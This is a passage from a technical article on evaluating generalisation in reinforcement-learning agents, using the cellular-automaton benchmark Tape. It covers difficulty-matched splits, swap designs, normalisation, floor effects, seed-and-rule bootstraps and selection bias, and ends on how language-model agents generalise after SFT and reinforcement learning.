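### Reweighting by rule type

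If the test set has too many chaotic rules, the tester can average the scores within each type and then combine the averages in the proportions of the training set:

reweighted score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the agent's average scores on the stable, periodic and chaotic held-out rules, and each w is the matching type's share of the training rules. In the last section's invented example, the agent's held-out score becomes 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 23%, which equals its training score, so the gap disappears.

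Reweighting can let a few rules strongly affect the score. Tape's main split has only two stable held-out rules, and the true-rule planner won one of its two episodes on them. Weighting the three rule types equally would raise the planner's held-out score from 6.7% to 22.2%, but if it had lost that one episode, the reweighted score would be 5.6%. Balancing the types before training avoids this because no rule then needs a large weight.

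A harder problem is that two rules of the same type can differ completely in difficulty. Pan defines the types by activity and entropy, and neither changes when 0s and 1s are swapped. Rule 0, the easiest rule, therefore has the same type as rule 255, which is impossible to win. Rule 4 likewise has the same type as rule 223. DQN agents trained on rule 4 alone won nearly every episode, but rule 223 never produces a tape of all zeros, because it gives a 0 only for the pattern 101 and two neighbouring cells can't both be the centre of that pattern.

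Grouping rules by how easily the goal can be reached would suit Tape better. The tester shouldn't group them by the agent's own scores, though, because if the agent did equally well on all the rules within each group, reweighting would remove the gap regardless of what the agent had learned.

For prediction puzzles, the tester can group individual answers by whether the evidence determines them, as Lžičař does in the 2026 revision of CellARC. If the puzzle's five examples show a cell's pattern, a lookup table gives the answer. If they don't, the answer may still follow from the rule's family. Exact solvers got such cells right for the families where this could be proved, while small trained models did far worse. Missing evidence can't explain those models' errors on these cells, though some of the cells may take more computation than others.

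### A reference for each set

Pan expresses both training and held-out scores as percentages of the planner's headline score of 18.7%. On this scale, plain DQN scores 39% on the training rules and 26% on the held-out ones. Dividing both scores by the same number can't correct for difficulty, because it leaves their ratio unchanged. Pan's own appendix calls for a new planner score whenever the mix of rule types changes.

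Dividing instead by the planner's 6.7% on the held-out rules raises the figure from 26 to 72, so DQN seems to do much better on rules it never trained on. But the planner ran only 30 episodes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 23 to 240.

Running the planner for more episodes would fix this and take little compute, since it needs no training. About 1,400 episodes, or about 47 per held-out rule, would reduce its typical sampling error to a tenth of its score. The planner was run for one episode per rule, while each learned agent's average is based on 1,200 per rule (20 episodes at each of three checkpoints for 20 seeds).

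A precise planner score could still mislead, because an agent can outscore this planner. On the half-sized tape, the PEARL-DQN agent trained on rule 30 alone would have a normalised score of 950 under that rule. A planner that samples random sequences of flips does well when many sequences work and badly when few do, but tasks with few working sequences aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for a neural network.

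Dividing an agent's score by a reference score is fair if an agent equally prepared for both sets of rules would reach the same percentage of the reference on each. As a rough check, the Bayesian controller scores 146% of the planner's success on the training rules (27.3/18.7) and 301% on the held-out ones (20.2/6.7). The two percentages should be about equal if the controller started with all 256 rules as candidates, and the second should be lower if it started with only the training rules. So either the planner's 6.7% is far too low, or harder rules reduce the planner's success much more than the controller's. Running the planner with a larger search budget would help distinguish these explanations, but Pan's main tables use only one budget.

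On the half-sized tape, a tester could replace the planner with an exact calculation. There are 65,536 tapes and 16 possible flips, so each rule has about a million transitions. A program can work backwards from the goal to find every tape that can reach it within 16 steps. The share of starting tapes on that list is the best possible success rate for an agent that knows the rule. Pan reports that the goal was reachable under every rule in a sweep at this size, so the sweep can't have included rule 255. The full-sized tape has about 130,000 times as many transitions per rule, so the same calculation would take far more computation.

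### Two agents on the same test

The most direct remedy is to compare agents trained on different rules but tested on the same ones. If A is the training rules and B is the held-out rules, A→B is the score of an agent trained on A and tested on B. The usual gap, A→A minus A→B, compares scores from two different tests. In B→B minus A→B, both agents take the same test, so a difference in test difficulty can't explain the gap.

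Wang and colleagues trained extra networks on all the state–action pairs to separate difficulty from failure to generalise. Nie and colleagues trained a separate model at each length, which allows the same distinction for a holdout-length split. Pan's main results table has a row for an agent trained on the test rules, but the row is empty.

The two agents need comparable training. A full Tape run gives an agent at least 208 episodes per rule if it trains on the 30 test rules, compared with 28 if it trains on the other 226. The agent trained on the test rules would get far more practice with each rule and have fewer rules to tell apart, which could explain part of its lead. A fairer comparison would train the other agent on 30 rules drawn from the 226.

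An alternative is to train the second agent on both A and B. This shows the effect of adding the test rules to the training rules rather than replacing them, as training on B alone does. The combined agent has more rules to learn in the same time, so it may do worse on B than an agent trained only on B.

Either way, the test rules are no longer new to the second agent. The tester should give it fresh starting tapes and shouldn't use its scores to improve the first agent.

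### Swapping the sets

Training on B also makes it possible to test in the opposite direction. The full swap design has four scores. In this invented example they are success rates:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent trained on A has a gap of 0.30 between its scores on A and B. Of this, 0.15 is transfer loss, the amount by which it scores lower on B than the agent trained on B does. The other 0.15 is the difference in difficulty, A→A minus B→B, which compares two agents tested on the rules they trained on. The transfer loss is the same in the opposite direction, since the agent trained on B scores 0.15 lower on A than the agent trained on A does.

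The agent trained on B scores 0.45 on both sets, but only because A is easier, which raises its score on A by 0.15 and offsets the 0.15 it loses by not having trained on A. Someone who looked only at this agent would wrongly conclude that it generalises perfectly.

The calculation assumes that the effects add up:

A→A = a + t
A→B = b + t − L
B→B = b
B→A = a − L

Here a and b are the scores that an agent trained on B would get on the two tests if switching tests cost nothing, L is the transfer loss, and t is the extra benefit of training on A, whichever test follows. Solving the equations gives

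L = [(A→A − A→B) + (B→B − B→A)] / 2

or half the sum of the two agents' gaps. In the example, that is (0.30 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The difficulty difference, a − b, is half the difference between the gaps, also 0.15, and t is zero.

If t isn't zero, a single same-test comparison gives the wrong answer. Suppose the scores are instead:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
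| B | 0.35 | 0.35 |

On test B, the agent trained on A now beats the agent trained on B, so B→B minus A→B gives a transfer loss of −0.05. On test A, A→A minus B→A gives 0.25. In the additive model, both figures follow from a transfer loss of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.15 for having trained on A. Averaging the two directions cancels that advantage, but it requires the transfer loss to be the same in both directions, which is doubtful if one set is much more varied than the other.

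Four scores can't test these assumptions, because four unknowns will always fit them exactly. A third set of rules would give nine scores and only six unknowns, leaving three checks on the assumptions. Packer and colleagues' nine pairings of Deterministic, Random and Extreme tasks have this form. But training with a fixed pole and testing with a variable one probably lowers the score more than the reverse, so a single L might not fit their results.

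The effects may also be additive on one scale but not on another. In the first example, the transfer loss is 0.15 in both directions, but that is a third of the 0.45 available on test B and a quarter of the 0.60 available on test A. The choice of scale matters a lot for Tape because its success rates are low.

### When training elsewhere works better

Agents trained outside the test conditions sometimes beat agents trained in them. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compare this to a tennis player who learns the basics better indoors than in the wind.

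The researchers rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small grid games and calculated the probability of every next state. They then added random noise to those probabilities, so that a ghost, for example, could occasionally jump to a place it couldn't normally reach. The noise was redrawn before each game. Some agents trained and were tested with noise, while others trained without it and were tested with it. The agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two methods that keep a table with a value for every state and action. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

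In many of the 60 game variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher. On one Pac-Man grid, it did so at both noise levels, with both learning methods and with both ways of exploring. The effect also appeared without added noise when agents trained against randomly moving ghosts and then faced ghosts that could teleport.

On another Pac-Man grid, the agent trained in the test conditions did better, and the two agents had tried noticeably different sets of state–action pairs in training. Across all the Pac-Man variants, training elsewhere tended to work when the two sets overlapped heavily. The evidence for this link is mixed, however. The reported correlation between the agents' difference in exploration and their difference in reward is 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, but under the definitions given, a positive correlation would mean that training elsewhere works better when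 the sets overlap less.

No policy can do better in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so the agents trained with noise hadn't found the best policy in 1,000 episodes. The experiment shows that some conditions are easier to learn in, not that unfamiliar rules are harmless. Bono and colleagues leave open how far the result extends beyond classical methods to deep reinforcement learning.

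B→B is the score one learning method achieved on B with one training budget, so it is not a ceiling, and it could be especially low on Tape. Most of the held-out rules are chaotic, so an agent trained only on them might rarely reach the goal and learn little. If it scored only as well as an agent trained on A, the calculated transfer loss would be zero, even though both agents were poor. Motwani and colleagues saw something similar with chains of mathematics problems. Models trained only on five-problem chains did worse on those chains than the original model.

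A tester can guard against this by training the second agent in several ways, such as for longer on B, or on A and then B. The best score is a better estimate of how well an agent prepared for B can do. The tester should keep some new episodes for the final score, because picking the best of several agents favours lucky ones.

### Normalising each task

Averages over a whole set can hide which tasks an agent fails. Stooke and colleagues met this problem in XLand, where an episode lasts 900 steps and a player earns a point for every step on which its goal is satisfied. A simple goal can pay for most of the episode, while a goal that an opponent keeps undoing may pay for only a few steps. Two invented games show how that distorts an average:

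| | Best possible score | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Game 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average score | 405 | 300 | 205 |
| Average share of the best | 100% | 37.5% | 75% |

Agent X has the higher average raw score even though it fails completely at one game. Dividing each score by the best possible score for that game before averaging puts agent Y ahead.

The best possible score in XLand is unknown, so Stooke and colleagues estimated it from their own trained agents. For each goal, they calculated how much the best mixture of those agents could earn against the toughest co-players available. The estimate rises as better agents appear. An agent that earns 30 when the best known score is 50 has a normalised score of 0.60, which drops to 0.40 if another agent reaches 75.

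They then ranked each agent's normalised scores from worst to best and recorded every percentile from the 0th to the 50th. An agent counted as better than another only if it was at least as good at all 51 points and strictly better at one or more. An agent that excelled at fewer than half the games and earned nothing on the rest would have a zero at all 51 points.

A moving estimate of this kind suits tracking progress, but it can hide transfer loss. Suppose the best possible score is 0.8 on both the training and the held-out tasks, and the best existing agent, trained only on the training tasks, scores 0.8 and 0.5. Another agent scores 0.6 and 0.375. Dividing its scores by the best existing agent's gives 0.75 on both sets, so its normalised gap is zero even though both agents lost skill on the held-out tasks. To avoid this, the reference agents would have to be as well prepared for the held-out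 tasks as for the training tasks.

Dividing by the best score also fails when that score is zero. Under rule 255, the normalised score would be 0/0. If the planner's single episode per held-out rule were used to estimate the best score, the normalised score would be undefined for 28 of Tape's 30 rules.

*Regret* is the best possible score minus the agent's score. It avoids division, and it is zero under rule 255 because every agent gets the best possible score there. Regret and the normalised score give hard tasks different weight. An agent that wins 50% of episodes where 100% is possible, and 5% where 10% is possible, has a normalised score of 0.5 in both cases, but its regret is 50 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second.

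If the best possible scores are known, the extra shortfall from the last section is the rise in average regret from training rules to held-out rules. A low value doesn't always mean that an agent generalises well, because if all the held-out rules were impossible, every agent's regret on them would be zero and a bad agent would seem to have improved.

### Matching the sets in advance

The remaining remedy is to measure difficulty before assigning tasks to sets. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, did this by testing people on the tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

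For the new version, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers later discarded many of the grids, keeping a task only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two tries. They measured a task's difficulty by the share of people who solved it completely, and formed the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. They didn't match the training set to these for difficulty, and it also took the tasks that most people found easy. Scores should therefore drop from training tasks to evaluation tasks even without any transfer loss.

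The true difference in difficulty between the sets is probably larger than one point. Between two and ten people attempted each task in the final sets. With about seven attempts per task and 120 tasks per set, luck alone would typically shift the measured difference between two sets by around two points. New tasks also went mainly to the private sets, while tasks that were already public stayed public. This matters little for people seeing the tasks for the first time, but a model may have trained on the older ones.

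Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, ran one solver on two of the matched sets. The solver scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, but a restriction on the semi-private run limited its use of tools and lowered its accuracy. Sampling error alone could also easily produce a difference of three points, since each set has 120 tasks (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026).

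The same approach would work on Tape with solvers in place of people. A tester could run the Bayesian controller under every rule, sort the rules by its success, pair neighbouring rules and toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes into training. Mirror-image rules would have to count as one item so that they stay on the same side of the split. The tester should then measure both sets again with new episodes, because the scores of rules that matched partly by luck will move apart, as happened with the selected photographs in the ImageNet retest. The two sets would be similarly difficult for the controller, but one might still be harder for a neural network.

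Matching can also make a test too easy to prepare for. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that if the public and private tasks come from the same distribution, a developer can generate millions of similar tasks and train on them until little about the private set is new. As evidence that this had happened, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used ARC's colour numbering although the prompt never mentioned it. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not how much that exposure raised its score.

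ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games with unstated rules and goals, has public and private sets that deliberately differ in difficulty and mechanics. The 25 public games are easier for both people and models. The 110 private games, split equally between a semi-private and a fully private set, are harder and use mostly different mechanics. A drop in score from public to private games therefore combines the effects of difficulty and novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard.

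The score adjusts for the difficulty of each level by comparing the agent's action count with a human baseline. Ten people try each game, and at least two must finish it. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and an agent takes a larger number, *a*, its score is (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%. A level that requires more actions from everyone has a larger *h*, so length alone doesn't lower the score.

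The baseline is a flawed measure of difficulty because it comes only from people who completed the level. If nine people finish an early level and two finish the last one, the baseline for the last level comes from two unusually capable or persistent players. The comparison gets stricter as levels get harder, so an agent exactly as good as an average person would appear to get worse.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, which was too low to compare sets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with a setup that let it keep notes. Scores are now high enough that two matched private sets, one of them available for training, could be used to measure transfer loss directly.

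## Metrics and sampling error

All of these remedies subtract or divide scores, and both operations are unreliable when scores are as low as Tape's because of a *floor effect*. When nearly every episode fails, scores cluster just above zero, and large differences in skill can produce tiny differences in score. Tape's seven agents all score between 3.6% and 5.6% on the held-out rules. DQN + RAD and DreamerV3 both lose 2.6 percentage points when the rules change, but that is 32% of DQN + RAD's success rate and 42% of DreamerV3's. An agent that fell from 80% to 77.4% would also lose 2.6 points, but few people would call that a failure to generalise.

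A floor effect also reduces the number of rules that can be used to rank agents. If no agent ever wins under a rule, they all tie on it, even if one gets within a cell of the goal and another leaves the tape further from the goal than it started. The ranking then depends on the few rules under which some agents sometimes win.

### Scoring how an episode ends

Besides strict success, Tape has two measures that give credit for getting close. *Final distance* is the share of wrong cells when the episode ends, averaged over episodes. *Soft success* is the share of episodes that end within a given tolerance of the goal. With 32 cells, Pan's tolerances of 0.03125, 0.0625 and 0.1 allow up to one, two and three wrong cells.

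These measures can rank agents differently, as three invented agents show:

| How the agent's episodes end | Strict success | Soft success (0.1) | Mean final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always with 3 wrong cells | 0% | 100% | 0.094 |
| Half at the goal, half with 16 wrong cells | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Always with 16 wrong cells | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

The first and third agents both score zero on strict success, although the first gets much closer to the goal. Final distance ranks the first agent above the second, even though only the second ever solves the task. Having few wrong cells also doesn't guarantee that the goal is few steps away. Three wrong cells are three steps from the goal under rule 204, but under other rules the goal may be unreachable from there. Some rules also reduce the number of 1s without the agent's help, so a tester should report the distance that random flips achieve.

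Averages designed to resist outliers make a floor effect worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. If more than three quarters of an agent's scores are zero, its interquartile mean is zero too. The paper also suggests a *performance profile*, which suits Tape better. It plots the share of scores above each threshold, and would show whether DQN's 4.8% comes from one or two rules it nearly always wins or from rare wins under many rules.

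### Distances that don't add up

The three measures constrain one another, so a reader can check a published table without the data. On the training rules, Pan reports strict success of 0.073 for DQN and soft success of 0.132 at a tolerance of 0.1. The mean final distance is highest if every episode ends as far from the goal as those two figures allow:

| How the episode ends | Share of episodes | Largest possible distance | Contribution |
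|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |
| Within the tolerance | 0.059 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Outside the tolerance | 0.868 | 1 | 0.868 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.874 |

The smallest possible mean is about 0.11, which occurs when every episode outside the tolerance has four wrong cells. Any mean from 0.11 to 0.874 would be consistent, but the reported figure is 0.927, which is exactly 1 − 0.073.

Pan anticipates questions about this match and explains it with an identity:

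mean distance = (1 − strict success) × mean distance of the failures

If failures end near the maximum distance, the last term is close to 1 and the mean distance is close to one minus the success rate. The identity is correct, but for DQN this approximation would require nearly every failure to end with all 32 cells wrong. According to the soft-success column, 6.4% of failures (0.059/0.927) end within three cells of the goal, so the mean distance across all failures can be at most 0.94.

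The single-rule experiments on the full-sized tape also conflict with the explanation. The agents that almost never won, on rules 108, 204, 30 and 110, had mean final distances between 0.23 and 0.53. A random tape has a distance of about 0.5. If DQN's failures outside the tolerance ended with half the cells wrong, its mean distance would be roughly 0.44. The true-rule planner's returns suggest similar distances. It lost all 22 of its episodes under chaotic rules, with an average return of −16.4 over 32 steps. If the reward at each step is minus the distance, its average distance was 0.51.

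The other six agents have the same problem as DQN. All 28 final distances (seven agents, two sets of rules and two horizons) equal one minus strict success. At H = 32, soft success is 1.8 times strict success on the training rules and 1.5 times on the held-out rules for every agent, up to rounding. The distance averaged over the whole episode equals 1 − 0.9 × strict success on both sets of rules. Separate measurements of seven algorithms would be very unlikely to fit the same formulas this closely, and explaining how the figures arose would require the raw episode records. Pan recommends these measures because they can distinguish agents that strict success cannot, but the published values add no information beyond strict success.

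The H = 64 scores have the same regularity. For all seven agents, they are 0.95 times the H = 32 scores on training rules and 0.85 times the H = 32 scores on held-out rules. The earlier argument that a slower clock caused the fall therefore holds only if the H = 64 scores are real, separate measurements. This check does not contradict the strict-success figures at H = 32.

### Luck with seeds and luck with rules

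Even a correct score would differ if someone repeated the experiment, because training with another seed produces a different agent and choosing other test rules changes the test.

*RE-0* (2026), a paper on robot agents that act by writing code, reports a result that depended on a lucky training seed. On a task called "spill", an untrained agent succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts and a trained one in all 50. The trained agent then succeeded in 49 of 50 fresh attempts, but two more agents trained on the same data with other seeds succeeded only 33 times each. The fresh attempts confirmed that the first trained agent was good, but not that the training method reliably improves agents.

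When every seed faces the same rules, the two kinds of luck combine in a simple formula, a special case of one in Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*:

variance of the average = σ²_seed/S + σ²_rule/R + σ²_both/(S × R)

S is the number of seeds and R is the number of rules. The first two σ terms measure how much scores vary between seeds and between rules, and σ_both measures variation specific to each seed-rule pair. Adding seeds shrinks the seed term and the σ_both term but doesn't change the rule term.

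Tape has S = 20 seeds and R = 30 rules. Pan calculates confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing results. Each of the 2,000 repetitions draws 20 seeds with replacement and averages their scores, and the middle 95% of those averages forms the interval. The 30 rules stay the same, so the intervals omit the middle term. The intervals are very narrow. For PPO on the held-out rules, the interval runs from 4.0% to 4.4%.

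The January version of Tape provides a rough estimate of the missing rule-sampling error. DQN's scores on its five held-out rules had a standard deviation of 0.167. With the same spread, an average over 30 randomly chosen rules would have a standard error of 0.167/√30 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points, which is larger than DQN's gap of about 2.5 points.

The January configuration was different, so the true figure could be higher or lower. For an average of 4.8%, the standard error could range from zero, if DQN wins equally often under every rule, to 3.9 points, if it always wins under some rules and never under the rest. The single-rule agents were close to the second pattern. Any such calculation is approximate because Pan didn't choose the test rules at random.

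Pan's narrow intervals suit the claim that these agents do worse on these 30 rules, but a claim about unfamiliar rules in general needs the wider ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

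### How error bars came to leave out the tasks

For years most reinforcement-learning papers lacked adequate error bars. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers typically trained three to ten agents per task and compared the average or median scores as if they were exact. Agarwal's team trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew samples from the results as small as those used in published papers. The medians of these samples were often misleading, and one published ranking was probably reversed.

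"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes computing confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples the training runs within each game and keeps the set of games fixed. The paper has accompanying software for this method. An appendix also resamples the games, to estimate how an algorithm would do on a different set of tasks, and this makes the intervals much wider.

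Bootstraps that keep the set of tasks fixed are still common. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes its intervals as a bootstrap "over tasks and seeds", but the procedure keeps every task and resamples only the seeds. Pan's January version recommended resampling both, but the April revision resamples only seeds.

Adding seeds reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. The paper found little value in using more than five on most tasks. On Tape, adding seeds would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 rules.

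Counting every episode as a separate result is worse still. Tape's held-out score for each agent averages 36,000 episodes, which would suggest a standard error of about 0.1 points. But 1,200 of those episodes share each rule. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

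Here n is the number of episodes per rule and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between rules. With the January spread, ρ is about 0.61 and the design effect is about 730. The 36,000 episodes therefore give as precise an estimate for rules in general as 49 episodes that each used a newly drawn rule.

Larger samples can make confidence intervals less trustworthy when the intervals leave out a source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which one language model grades another. The usual standard errors left out the error from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, and were 53–70% too small. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed but the estimates still contained that error, so the intervals missed the true value more often.

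### Resampling seeds and rules together

To account for chance variation from both seeds and rules, a tester can arrange an agent's scores in a table with one row per seed and one column per rule. Each repetition of the bootstrap draws 20 rows and 30 columns, both with replacement, and averages the scores where they intersect. A rule drawn twice counts twice for every seed. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval.

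This is Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap. No bootstrap of this general kind can be exact for such a table, but Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, show that this one usually overestimates the variance slightly. At worst, its estimate is about three times the true variance, which makes an interval about 1.7 times as wide as it should be. Treating every entry as independent can underestimate the variance by a factor of thousands in very large data sets.

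When all seeds face the same test items, each bootstrap repetition has to use the same draw of items for every seed. Separate draws let lucky and unlucky items cancel out across seeds, which makes the variance due to items too small by a factor equal to the number of seeds. On Tape, that mistake would turn a standard error of 3 points into about 0.7. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples three seeds and draws items separately within each one, so it has this problem if its seeds share items. Three seeds also allow only ten different combinations, so the resulting interval is crude.

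Thirty rules is a small sample for any of these methods. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which standard errors that account for grouping tend to be too small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true scores and found the same problem with both the standard formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), and its grouped version. For grouped questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the spread between groups directly.

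The standard formula fails when the observed success rate is zero. The planner lost all 22 times under chaotic rules, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for simple success rates, runs from 0% to 15%.

### Comparing agents rule by rule

Most of the uncertainty from rules can disappear when two agents face the same ones. These are invented success rates, in percent:

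| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Standard error | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Either agent's average could easily be 20 points away from its average over rules in general, but X's 4-point lead has a standard error of only 1, because both agents faced the same rules and a hard rule lowers both scores. If each agent had faced its own random set of five rules, the standard error of the difference would have been about 25. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than comparisons of separate averages can.

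A paired bootstrap uses the same draws for both agents. *VLA-Retain* (2026) resamples 40 families of robot tasks and applies each draw to a model before and after tuning. As the paper states, its intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the training seed. Tape's intervals have the opposite omission.

The ID–OOD gap can't be paired by rule because no rule is in both sets. Pan instead pairs by seed, subtracting each agent's held-out score from its own training-rule score. This removes luck that affects both scores, but not the luck of which rules were held out. Comparing differently trained agents on the same test has the further advantage that their scores can be paired by rule. Ranking seven agents involves 21 pairwise comparisons, and about one would look significant at the 5% level even if all seven were equal. The software library *evalci* (2026) adjusts for every comparison,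 including those a researcher might leave out of the paper.

### Drawing the split again

To find out what would have happened if the agents had trained on different rules, the experimenter has to draw a new split and train again, because bootstrapping cannot show this.

If only 20 training runs are possible, it is better to spread them over several splits. Pan's interval for PPO implies that held-out scores vary by about 0.45 points between seeds, far less than the 3 points estimated for a new draw of rules. The standard error is then about 3.1 points for one split with 20 seeds, 1.4 for five splits with four seeds each, and 0.7 for 20 splits with one seed each. These figures assume independent splits, although random splits of the same pool share some test rules.

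Tape has only 256 rules, so an experimenter could hold out every rule once by dividing them into eight groups of 32, each with eight rules that are their own mirror images and 12 mirror-image pairs. Each of eight training rounds would leave out a different group. With three seeds per round, this would take 24 runs per agent, close to the 20 that Pan used.

Every rule would then have one score from agents that never trained on it and another from agents that did. Subtracting one from the other for each rule removes differences in difficulty, and averaging over all 256 rules removes the sampling error from choosing only 30. This would measure transfer loss far more directly than the published gap does. Continuous physical parameters can't be listed exhaustively, so the best an experimenter can do with them is draw many splits.

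### Scores that improve by selection

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test scores to choose what to report. Agarwal and colleagues found two Atari methods whose published results broke that assumption. For one of them, CURL, the published score was the best of ten evaluations during training. The published figures put CURL ahead of an older method, DER, but DER came out far above CURL when Agarwal and colleagues scored it the same way.

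The scores reported for the SUNRISE method came from the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight versions of a setting that had no effect and picked the best version for each game. This selection alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

On Tape, the same effect would shrink DQN's 2.5-point gap by up to two fifths if checkpoints were picked by their held-out scores. One evaluation on the held-out rules has 600 episodes, and with the January spread between rules, chance would move its score by about half a point. The best of 20 evaluations would then be about one point too high on average, even if the agent had stopped improving. Pan's average of the last three evaluations avoids this.

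Testing on new starting tapes can show that a checkpoint scored well by luck, but only testing on new rules can show that the experimenter tuned the agent to particular test rules. Some evaluators keep their test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that scores models on data their developers never see. Tape's rules can't be secret, because anyone can list all 256. In the eight-group design, every rule is a test rule in some round, so the experimenter would have to choose the settings afresh in each round, using only that round's training rules.

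## Changed rules and unseen games for language-model agents

Tape agents start from random weights, so they have practised only the rules on their training list. A language model may have learned about other rules, because before any reinforcement learning it goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. That text very probably includes descriptions of rules 30 and 110, which are famous, so an experimenter who leaves rule 30 out of the reinforcement learning can't assume that it is new to the model.

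Pretraining also allows much bigger changes between training and test. A network with 33 inputs can't switch from Tape to a shopping website, but a language model can at least read the instructions. Studies of these agents therefore use the word "generalisation" for three quite different tests:

| Test | What the agent learns from the prompt | Equivalent on Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Stated new rule | The changed rule | The agent receives the rule's eight outputs |
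| Hidden new rule | Only that it must work the rule out | The agent sees the tape and the clock |
| New environment | Usually the new goal and commands | The agent moves from Tape to another game |

An agent that fails when the prompt states the rule may have ignored the prompt. If the rule is hidden, the agent may have failed to find it or to plan with it. In a new environment, unfamiliar wording or tools may also have caused the failure.

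### New card values and new directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the stated rules between training and test in two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gives these new values. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. Its actions are compass directions such as "northeast" in training and turns such as "slightly left" in the test.

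The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation of correct answers. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the new rules, in percent:

| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
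| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The V-IRL scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. Both kinds of training started from the same model and were evaluated on the same test, so a harder test can't explain why one helped and the other hurt. A harder test could help explain why all the GeneralPoints scores are low, since the study didn't measure whether the new card values make the puzzles harder. In V-IRL, the streets stay the same and only the commands change, so that test is closer to a change of interface than a change of dynamics.

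A program also checked the models' answers and let them try again. Reinforcement learning improved the text score under the new card values by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

### Training method or training data

Later studies reproduced the failure of SFT but disputed the reason for it. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tested successive checkpoints on the card game. The score under the new card values rose early in SFT, then declined while the score under the training rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss if it started from a suitable checkpoint, but it rarely beat the early peak. Chu and colleagues had therefore compared reinforcement learning with a model whose score under the new card values had already peaked and declined.

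Using the early peak for comparison favors SFT, though, because Jin and colleagues found it by looking at scores under the held-out rule. Someone with only the training rule wouldn't know when to stop training, since the usual test loss was still falling.

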